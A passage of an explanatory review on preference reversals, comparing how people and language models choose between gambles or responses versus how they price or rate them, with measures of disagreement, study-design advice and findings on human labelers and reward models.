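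They also found that fewer reversals didn't mean better answers. Two methods can agree because people make the same mistakes in both. Some questions had only one sensible answer, such as the cash value of a certain $12. Ignoring errors of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of participants got both such questions wrong when answering with probabilities, compared with 17% when answering with money.

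Berg and colleagues offer the best case for noise. They compared purely hypothetical bets with bets that people played out for no money. The null model failed for the hypothetical bets. It was compatible with the results for the played bets, but there were only 141 observations of those, so the support is weak. But *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) studied payments at different dates and found about as many reversals as Tversky and colleagues had, even after adjusting for variable and imprecise answers. On balance, noise explains some reversals and can exaggerate their asymmetry, but it doesn't explain the large effect that appears when people put a money value on bets.

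### Measures for repeated answers

Suppose that a judge answers the same question many times, or that a researcher samples a language model repeatedly. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A, and $q$ the share of valuations that put A higher. If the researcher collected the two sets of answers separately, a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn valuation will disagree with probability

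$$D = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

If $p=0.8$ and $q=0.35$, the judge chooses A and values B higher in $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$ of these pairings, and chooses B and values A higher in $0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.07$, so the expected disagreement is 0.59.

Some of the disagreement comes from pairing the answers at random. With 100 answers of each kind, 80 choices favor A but only 35 valuations do. Even if all 35 are paired with choices of A, the other 45 choices of A must be paired with valuations that favor B. The minimum possible disagreement is therefore $|p-q|$, here 0.45, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of choices and valuations that favor A. The net shift, $p-q$, has the same size but also has a sign, which is positive when choices favor A more often than valuations do.

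| | $p$ | $q$ | Expected disagreement | Minimum | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| Same preference, some noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fair coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A disagreement rate alone can't distinguish a net shift from noise. Two fair coins disagree half the time, nearly as often as the methods in the worked case, but they have no net shift. In the experiments by Berg and colleagues, the reversal rate was similar for hypothetical bets (41%) and played ones (39%), but the net shift toward the P-bet in choices fell from 28 points to 11.

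When the same person gave both the choice and the valuation, researchers should count the disagreements directly. In Experiment I, the formula for $D$ gives 51%, but the actual figure was 46%.

Small samples inflate the minimum. If a researcher flips two fair coins ten times each, the difference between their shares of heads, $|p-q|$, will average about 0.18, although the true difference is zero. Averaging over hundreds of pairs of items doesn't remove this error, because every pair errs in the same direction. Flipping each coin a hundred times reduces the average to about 0.06.

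The researcher can get around this by repeating each method. Two choices by the same judge disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 0.32 in the worked case, and two valuations disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, or 0.455. Their average, 0.3875, is the noise floor. Disagreement between the methods exceeds this floor by 0.2025, and the excess always equals the square of the net shift (here $0.45^2$). If both methods act like fair coins, the excess averages zero even with ten samples per method, provided the researcher compares each answer only with the other nine when measuring disagreement within a method.

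The net shift has no such bias, but averaging it over many pairs requires A to mean the same thing in each pair. With bets, A can always be the P-bet. Two written responses have no natural labels, so the tester has to define A by a property, such as being the longer response or the more cautious one. If A is just whichever response came first in the file, shifts in opposite directions will cancel.

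### Ties

Ratings often tie, especially on short scales, while many comparison forms don't allow ties. Suppose labelers compare 100 pairs of responses and also rate each response. The ratings tie in 30 pairs, agree with the comparison in 56, and contradict it in 14. The reversal rate is 14% if no ties count as reversals, 20% if tied pairs are excluded, 29% if half the ties count as reversals, and 44% if they all do.

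Only the 14 are strict reversals. A tie may mean that the labeler sees no difference or that the scale is too coarse to show one, and neither contradicts the comparison. Splitting ties can even create disagreement where there are no reversals. A judge who always chooses A but gives both responses the same rating would get $q=0.5$ and an expected disagreement of 50%. The sound rule is to count ties separately under each method, calculate $p$ and $q$ from the answers that aren't ties, and report how many of those there are.

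### A design that can detect a reversal

The same judges should judge the same items under both methods. If one group rates and another compares, any difference between the groups will look like an effect of the method. Judges should also repeat some items within each method, to measure how much their answers vary by chance, and the repeats have to be independent. The repeats in Experiment III were not independent, because students heard their earlier answers before giving the final ones, so they can't be used to measure how much the answers would have varied. Loomes and Pogrebna separated repeats with other questions. With a language model, a fresh session for each answer keeps the repeats independent.

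To balance order, each response should appear first in half of the comparisons, and half of the judges should rate the responses before comparing them. Ratings of A and B should also come from the same session where possible. In Braga's example, someone values A at 1 and B at 2 on half of days, and A at 3 and B at 4 on the rest, so this person prefers B every day. But if the values for A and B come from independently drawn days, A will be higher a quarter of the time. A labeler who is strict on Monday and generous on Friday could produce the same result, which would look like a net shift.

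Dominance checks are items in which one option is better in every respect. Collins and James offered a 70% chance of $42 against a 25% chance of $40, and 6.7% of people chose the second. For written responses, a check could pair a correct answer with a copy that is missing one step. Judges who fail many checks aren't reading carefully or haven't understood the task, so their reversals are weak evidence about their preferences.

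The analysis should also account for the similarity between answers from the same judge. The 1,038 cases in Experiment I came from 173 students who judged six pairs each, and treating those cases as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole judges instead of single answers avoids this. To generalize to new prompts, the researcher should resample prompts as well.

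### Separating the form of the answer from the number of options

Rating responses one at a time and comparing them side by side differ in both the response mode and the number of responses the judge sees. A reversal between the two can't show which difference caused it. A crossed design varies them separately:

| | One response at a time | Both responses together |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Rate A, then rate B later | Rate A and B side by side |
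| Choose | Read A, then B, then choose without looking back | Choose between A and B side by side |

Suppose response A wins 40% of the time when judges rate responses one at a time, 60% when they rate them side by side, and 65% when they choose between them side by side. Seeing both responses accounts for 20 points of the shift, and choosing instead of rating accounts for 5. A team with these results could keep its rating scale and show judges both responses together.

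The bottom left cell is the hardest to run well, because judges have to remember the first response while they read the second, which could affect their choice. A team that can't run all four cells can drop it. The other three are enough to break down the difference between single ratings and side-by-side choices, but they can't show whether seeing both responses would affect choices as much as it affects ratings.

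## Do language models choose one gamble and price the other higher?

Language models often choose one gamble but price the other higher, and they do so in the same direction as people. In a preregistered 2026 experiment, a researcher sent 25,920 separate requests, with no memory carried between them, to four language models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models chose the P-bet much more often than they priced it higher.

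### The experiment with 25,920 calls

The researcher used 28 pairs of bets, each with a P-bet and a $-bet. In some pairs the average payoffs were nearly equal, and in others one bet had a modest advantage. Eight more pairs were dominance checks. For every pair, the researcher asked which bet the model preferred and, in two separate calls, what price it would sell each bet for.

The main wording gave the odds as decimals. A second gave them as fractions in a bulleted list, and a third kept the decimals but described the bets in terms of ownership. The models answered at the lowest and highest reasoning settings their providers offered, which change how much a model reasons before answering. Each model answered every question ten times per wording and setting, for a total of 25,920 calls (36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 wordings × 4 models × 2 settings × 10 answers).

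These are the averages across the four models for the main wording:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Net shift toward the P-bet in choices | 29.4 points | 20.1 points |

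The net shift is the first row minus the second. It is more informative than the total because two coin flips would differ about as often as the models' choices and prices did at the lowest settings, but would have no net shift. The models' choices and prices conflicted about four times as often in the classic direction as in the opposite one.

The table also suggests that extra reasoning made the models much less erratic, though their choices and prices still favored different bets. Total disagreement was 14.2 points above the minimum at the lowest reasoning settings and 3.6 points above it at the highest. This excess comes from pairing variable answers at random. Extra reasoning removed three-quarters of it but reduced the net shift by only about a third.

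Disagreement fell in all four models, most in Claude Opus 4.7 and least in GPT-5.5. It was low on the dominance checks, so the models could generally identify the better bet when one was better in every respect. Refusals and the order of the bets are unlikely to explain these results, since no model refused outright, only nine answers were unreadable, and each bet appeared first equally often.

The same reversal could happen in ordinary use. Suppose a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model might recommend pursuing the first lead but, in a separate prompt, put a higher value on the second.

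### Ties could account for part of the shift

The researcher counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties and split them evenly between the two bets. As with tied ratings, splitting ties could create a net shift without any strict reversals. If a model priced every bet at its average payoff and chose the safer one when the averages were equal, pairs with equal averages would show a net shift of 50 points, even though the model never priced the $-bet higher.

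*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) offered nine models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of them, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview, nearly always picked the option with the higher average payoff. When the averages were equal, most of the nine usually picked the sure amount, taking the gamble in 11% to 38% of trials.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. A model would switch there if it chose the option with the higher average payoff and took the sure amount when the two tied at 10 tokens.

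Preferring the safer of two equally valuable bets isn't inconsistent. The headline rates can't show how much of the net shift this preference explains. It could matter more at high reasoning settings, where a model is more likely to calculate the averages exactly. A count of strict reversals would be better evidence, especially for pairs whose average payoffs differ by more than 25 cents.

### A reversal between sets of answers

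In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the same person chose between gambles and priced them, whereas in the experiment with models, the choices and prices came from independent calls. The model result is therefore a reversal between two distributions of answers, and it doesn't show that a model would contradict itself within one conversation.

A model's preferences may vary from call to call. On some calls it might be cautious, both choosing the P-bet and pricing it higher, and on others bold, choosing the other bet and pricing that one higher. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports the idea that one model can have several rankings. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, as does the Bradley-Terry model. All the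 models tested violated this rule by more than noise around any single ranking could explain.

But a crowd alone wouldn't produce a large net shift. If the mix of cautious and bold respondents were the same for both questions, the share of choices favoring the P-bet should roughly match the share of price rankings favoring it. The match is only rough because the two prices also came from separate calls, which can distort their order, as in Braga's example. The shares would differ by 20 or 30 points only if the question itself changed the mix, and that would still violate procedure invariance at the level of the model.

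Asking both questions in one conversation would be closer to the human experiments, but Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that models tend to stay consistent with answers they have already given in the same chat. A model might then match its price to its earlier choice, which would hide the disagreement. The independent design is the relevant one for anyone who collects choices in one batch of calls and scores in another, because they will get the separate distributions.

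### Copying the literature, or just writing more

Textbooks and papers have described preference reversals for decades, so the models may have learned the pattern from them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this kind of copying with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of a scientific paper to read, then had them accept or reject coin-toss bets.

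With no abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. The figure rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, even though the abstract presented loss aversion as a bias. It was 1.04 after an abstract that reported very little loss aversion. Qwen's figure moved in the same direction but much less, to 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. In another test, a fictitious experiment on 43 people influenced the models about as much as one on 10,583.

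This makes copying plausible but doesn't show that it caused the reversals. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of the copying came from following that instruction. A paper in the prompt may also have a stronger influence than one among billions of training documents. A better test would use gambles that don't resemble the published ones and check whether the reversals persist.

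The effect of reasoning is also hard to isolate. At the highest settings, the models' visible answers averaged 452 tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 47, and longer answers might improve consistency regardless of the reasoning they contain. Length doesn't explain Gemini's result, since its disagreement fell even though its answers became slightly shorter. But a provider's reasoning setting can change several things at once, so the experiment measures only the setting's overall effect.

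### Prices for single items against direct comparisons

The closest thing to a replication uses flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the most the user would pay for each item. In separate calls, they showed two items with list prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. Both answers are in dollars, so scale compatibility can't easily explain a difference between them.

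Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $220 and up to $420 for one listed at $360. The first flight is then the better deal by $20, so in a direct comparison the second should need to be $20 cheaper to be equally good. If the direct comparison gives $70 instead, the amounts conflict but the first flight is still preferred. If it shows that the second flight could cost $30 more and be equally good, the preference has reversed.

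Reversals were rare, even though the two methods often gave different amounts. In 48 comparisons per model, with 15 calls per question, the amounts differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, but the methods supported opposite winners in only 2% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had six reversals and GPT-5.5 had one, although the amounts differed significantly in more than 80% of comparisons for both models.

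Someone who only wants to know which flight to book would usually get the same answer from both methods, but someone who needs to know how much better it is would often get different answers. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both methods clearly favored opposite offers, so noise could hardly have produced many of the reversals they counted, but this rule also misses weaker reversals. The reversal rate also depends on the items, because a small distortion can reverse only close decisions.

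### Votes and maximum payments

Economists who estimate the monetary value of clean rivers have long worried about the format of their survey questions. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models an existing survey about improving water quality and told them to advise a household of four. The models voted yes or no on policies that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. In an earlier round, the four older models instead named the highest tax the household should accept.

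The votes and the stated maximums differed most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. At a household income of $75,000, Haiku voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, including those at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. When asked for a maximum, Haiku gave median answers from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini gave medians from $400 to $1,200. The household in the question about maximums earned $100,000, which should have made the answers higher.

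This is a preference reversal, because the votes favored the policy with its $3,000 tax over no policy, even though the maximum payments were below $3,000. The cause may simply be a general bias toward yes. Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of the yes and no options, and they acknowledge that such a bias could explain why some models approved the policies at almost any price.

The maximum payments were also unstable. Haiku's were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it gave only a number, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. A disagreement between formats is hard to interpret if a small change in the instructions alters the results of one of them this much.

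The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did better on the votes. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 voted yes 0% of the time and Terra 8%, and both passed every scored test of whether their answers responded sensibly to price, income and the size of the improvement. But the values estimated from their votes still averaged about four times the human figures for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. Alexander and Kling didn't ask either model for its maximum payment, so these results don't show whether the two formats agree.

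Researchers can also infer prices from choices instead of asking for them. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms and used 240 choices to estimate what each feature was worth. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable estimates, which were generally higher than human ones. The estimates rose when the user was on a business trip and fell when the user was a student. Smaller models often picked whichever room came first, and some of their choices implied a preference for paying more. Comparing estimates like these with prices the same models state outright would directly test for reversals.

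### Ratings of outcomes against choices

Marks and Vollberg's experiment is closer to rating responses. They had models rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and then choose between gambles and sure amounts. The ratings are only verbal reports, and Marks and Vollberg don't treat them as evidence that models feel anything.

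When the models rated one outcome at a time, small amounts received surprisingly strong ratings and larger amounts added little. To describe this, Marks and Vollberg fitted curves of the form

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount, $v(x)$ is the strength of the rating, $\beta$ sets its overall level and $\rho$ its sensitivity to larger amounts. If $\rho$ is 1, a £10 win gets ten times the rating of a £1 win. At 0.2, it gets only 1.6 times the rating. The estimates for single ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.37.

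Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the outcomes together in one prompt. Their estimates rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. In a third version, the models rated one outcome at a time but could see their earlier ratings, and the estimates averaged between 0.34 and 0.56. Because that version kept the form of the answer the same, it is good evidence that having something to compare with changes the ratings.

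Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they judged each outcome alone. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains almost the maximum positive rating but large losses only about half the maximum negative rating. This counts against the idea that models simply copy famous biases, since the best-known bias is to weigh losses more than gains. The difference between gains and losses largely disappeared in the models' choices.

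Marks and Vollberg caution against concluding that models use one set of values for rating and another for choosing, because a choice always involves a comparison and a single rating doesn't. When the models could compare outcomes while rating them, the preference for gains usually weakened or disappeared too. The models' ratings also did not predict their choices reliably better than the amounts of money did. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a difference between separate and joint evaluation than of a difference between rating and choosing.

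### Stated principles against choices in context

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Gu and colleagues applied this distinction to language models by asking them for a general principle and then for decisions in specific situations. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if swerving would make it hit one person, or two. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general and specific questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

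These differences are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. Someone can consistently approve of sacrificing one person to save five but not to save two. Also, one of the general questions was about what other people prioritize, not what the model prefers.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the values a model states and the values it acts on depends heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give. The study ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models, once from direct comparisons of the values and once from decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the direct comparisons but had to decide in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When neutral answers were available in both tasks,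 many correlations fell to around zero or below, because some models hardly ever chose one option over the other. A model that is forced to choose can therefore appear to have a preference when it is indifferent.

Decisions in written dilemmas are hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices are better evidence of what they will do than hypothetical decisions are. But the paper has no second measure, such as a price for each task, that could reveal a reversal.

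### Are newer and reasoning models more consistent?

On simple gambles, the answer is mostly yes. Mikaelson and colleagues compared fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 and found that newer and larger ones were generally more stable and closer to risk neutral, meaning they valued a gamble closer to its average payoff. They attribute the stability to models calculating that average, which gives the same result however the researcher words the question.

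Claude Opus 5 is a clear exception among the latest models. Swapping the order of the options changed the value it gave the gamble by 0.95 tokens, and presenting all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed it by 1.46. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more averse to risk than Claude Opus 5 and often refused to answer.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a similar divide between reasoning models and conversational ones. They tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always maximizes the average payoff, and barely changed with the order of the options. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested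 that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the divide.

Models that can't reason before they answer seem to make less stable choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models that had to choose between investments with a single token. All twelve were averse to risk, and their rankings of the investments were nearly free of cycles. But moving an option or adding a clearly worse one changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another, which could change their choice when the preference was weak.

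Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report a trend in the opposite direction. On six questions known to produce irrational preferences in people, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, Claude 3 Haiku three times and Claude 3 Opus four times. On questions about beliefs, such as forecasts, more advanced models became more rational. The result doesn't contradict the newer evidence, because six questions are few and these models predate current reasoning models. But it does show that greater capability alone needn't make preferences more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues didn't find a simple trend either. In their results, more capable models had better agreement between stated and revealed values under only one of three sets of answer options.

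The studies with encouraging results, by Mikaelson et al. and Ge et al., varied the wording, order and layout of choices but didn't ask the models to state prices. A model can be stable across all those changes and still put a higher price on the bet it rejects. GPT-5.5 and the other models in the 25,920-call experiment still had a net shift of 20 points at their highest reasoning settings. Gambles also suit models that calculate, because a model can use the average payoff both to choose and to set prices, whereas a judge comparing two condolence letters has no such formula.

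## Do human labelers order responses differently when they rate them?

Labelers who rate responses often prefer a different response than labelers who compare them, but much of that difference could appear even if the format had no effect. In the best-known study, Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons of the same responses disagree about 60% of the time. Most of those disagreements involve a tie, and the people who rated the responses were not the people who compared them.

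### What the 60% contains

The human part of the study used 500 pairs of responses. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared the two responses in a pair. Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. Four workers judged each item, which gave 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. The researchers combined three workers' answers per item, ordered each pair by its ratings, and checked whether that order matched the comparison. They did the same for 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

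A pair counted as consistent only if both methods named the same winner or both gave a tie. That happened for 40.6% of the workers' pairs and 42% of the model's. (The paper's introduction swaps the two disagreement rates, which should be 59.4% for people and 58% for the model.) Regrouping the published results separates the ties from the reversals:

| | Workers | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
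| Tie under both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Different winners (strict reversal) | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In about three-quarters of the workers' disagreements, one method produced a tie, which doesn't contradict a win under the other. Strict reversals make up 14.2% of the workers' pairs, or 34% of those that had a winner under both methods. For the model, the figures are 8.9% and 38%. If ratings were unrelated to comparisons, about half of the pairs with a winner under both methods would be reversals, so 34% is still a lot.

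The forms affected the number of ties. The instructions on the comparison form were to use the "equally good/bad" option sparingly, but two ratings can match without anyone intending a tie. Rounding probably added more ties. In their examples, Bansal and colleagues average three ratings and round the result to a whole number, so averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would both become 6.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparison prompt had no tie option. The researchers showed the model each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. These ties measure how easily the order swayed the model, not whether it found the responses equally good.

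### Two groups of workers

According to the paper's appendix, 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so the study can't show that any labeler reversed a preference. But Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, cite it as a study in which the same annotators did both tasks.

Because different people did the two tasks, agreement between ratings and comparisons should be judged against how often people agree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked each worker's comparison against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement. That figure includes half a point for each case where only one side called a tie, while the 40.6% agreement between ratings and comparisons gives no credit for those cases. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons rises to 63.1% (40.6 plus half of the 45.0% of cases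 where only one side called a tie). Changing the format as well as the person therefore didn't visibly reduce agreement.

The comparison isn't exact, because 63.1% comes from comparing one group of three workers with another, and groups should be less noisy than a single worker. This could hide a modest effect of format, which would be hard to detect anyway because two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of ties would agree about 56% of the time.

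Different people may also have rated the two responses in a pair, as they did in the paper's examples. If a lenient worker rates A and a strict one rates B, A can score higher without being better. Single ratings also varied a good deal, with one worker's rating differing from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Reversals were more common on close pairs. The two responses' ratings were 1.28 points apart on average in the workers' strict reversals, compared with 1.58 when both methods named the same winner. Either noise or a small, real change in what people value would produce that pattern.

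### What the workers thought they were judging

To look for such a change, Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their answers for 50 instructions, again with separate groups for the two tasks. One instruction was to explain what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, given a long description of it. The first response summarized the description, and the second copied it until it hit the length limit. On average, raters gave the summary a 5 and the copy a 4, and one of them gave the copy a 2 for repeating the input. But all three workers who compared the responses chose the copy, because it contained more information.

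This fits Hsee's idea that people notice completeness more easily when they have something to compare with. A second example points to a different cause, which is that people comparing responses may favor the more interesting one. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke some of them. Raters checked the rules and gave the responses 4 and 2. Two of the three workers who compared the responses side by side chose the one rated 2, even though it broke more rules, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison".

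These examples suggest what to test, but they don't establish a general direction. Bansal and colleagues describe the second as a case where comparisons favored the denser response, whereas their abstract mentions a case where ratings did. They did rule out one simple explanation, that either format systematically favored longer responses. Chosen and rejected responses were equally long on average (49.5 words), and ratings didn't rise with length.

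The researchers also tried a third format, in which people saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The order from these ratings disagreed with the order from the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so the disagreement could come from seeing the responses together, which is how Bansal and colleagues interpret it. But they didn't collect the separate ratings a second time, and two rounds of separate ratings might have disagreed nearly as often. The 58% again includes ties.

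### Reward models do best under the format they learned from

The training results are harder to attribute to noise. For 553 new instructions, Bansal and colleagues had each of their two reward models, one trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and one on its comparisons, pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Human workers then judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each one. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca response:

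| How people judged the picks | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

When people compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons had a win rate of 45.1%, against 39.2% for the other model. When people rated them instead, the other model led by 0.7 points, which is negligible because each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. Even the 5.9-point lead under comparisons is only moderately strong evidence by itself.

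The researchers collected 46,500 comparisons and 24,600 ratings, so the comparison-trained model had more data. That could explain the result, but more data should have helped the model under both kinds of judging. Ties may explain part of the result. Each tie gives half a point to each side, so a format with many ties makes any advantage look smaller.

The pattern persisted in two variations with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. When the researchers built both reward models on a different language model, RoBERTa-Large, the rating-trained one won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. They also converted the ratings into pairs and trained a reward model on them with the pairwise loss. That model still did better than the comparison-trained one when judged by ratings (46% against 42%) and worse when judged by comparisons (45% against 47.3%). The difference therefore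 seems to come from the judgments themselves rather than from how the reward model learns from them.

In those checks, the same AI judge provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the reward models may have learned the judge's tendencies in each format. The human results don't have this problem. A reward model trained on an AI judge's comparisons did especially well when people made comparisons, which suggests that people and the AI judge shift their standards in similar ways when they compare responses. This is the best evidence in the study that format matters, although it doesn't identify which qualities count for more or less.

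### How much one labeler's ratings vary

Ghafouri and colleagues provide evidence on the noise floor for labelers. They searched two datasets for people who disagreed with themselves. In PRISM, people score language models' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

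By this count, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. Neither figure cleanly measures repeat reliability. For PRISM, the researchers matched only the prompts, and 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt but different responses, which may well deserve different scores. In an appendix robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The rate in that check was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which would make sense if most of the variation came from differences between the responses.

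In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

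These cases show that large swings happen, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate because they selected cases whose scores differed. Their classification also depends on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which explains why they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

PluriHarms gives a better idea of frequency, but from only seven pairs of prompts. In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. The other four pairs differed in meaning, so many of their score differences were appropriate.

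Two of the equivalent pairs show the difference between noise and a net shift. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences canceled out and the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and the averages also differed (79.6 and 64.7). Adding more labelers would fix the noise in the first pair but not the shift in the second.

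An older machine translation study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), measured repeat reliability more directly. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When people judged the same translations again, alpha was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for ratings on a five-point scale. Between different people, it was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings. People were far from perfectly consistent, but they agreed with themselves about twice as well as with one another. Comparisons were somewhat more repeatable than ratings, but agreement between people was nearly the same for both.

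### Does filtering inconsistent raters remove noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this result. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation within random sets of that person's ratings. A value well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

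This differs from giving the same answer to a repeated question, because prompts about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, and a careful rater who notices the difference will give more varied scores. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Keeping only that half therefore selects a stricter group, so some verdicts would flip even if nobody had answered at random.

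The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt. The result flipped on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, compared with votes drawn from all raters. They don't give the total number of prompts behind the 18.6%. The simulation does show that the choice of raters can change safety labels when each item gets only a few votes.

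Some researchers would handle the problem with a richer noise model, for example one that estimates each labeler's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a missing preference, a preference that depends on wording and a misread item need different treatment, and that the errors they found lean in one direction. They are right about the first point, because no statistical adjustment can recover an opinion a person never had. The second point relies on the link between inconsistency and lenient harm ratings, but the measure may partly create that link.

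Inattention doesn't fully explain labelers' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Individual cases are still ambiguous, since someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have no preference or may have moved the slider carelessly. Screening people by background wouldn't help much, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

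The researchers reject the argument that errors average out, because averaging removes only random errors. They also expect human judgments to remain important in safety training, personalization and evaluation, even as automatic checks spread. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering by their measures would produce better reward models.

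### When the same people rate and compare

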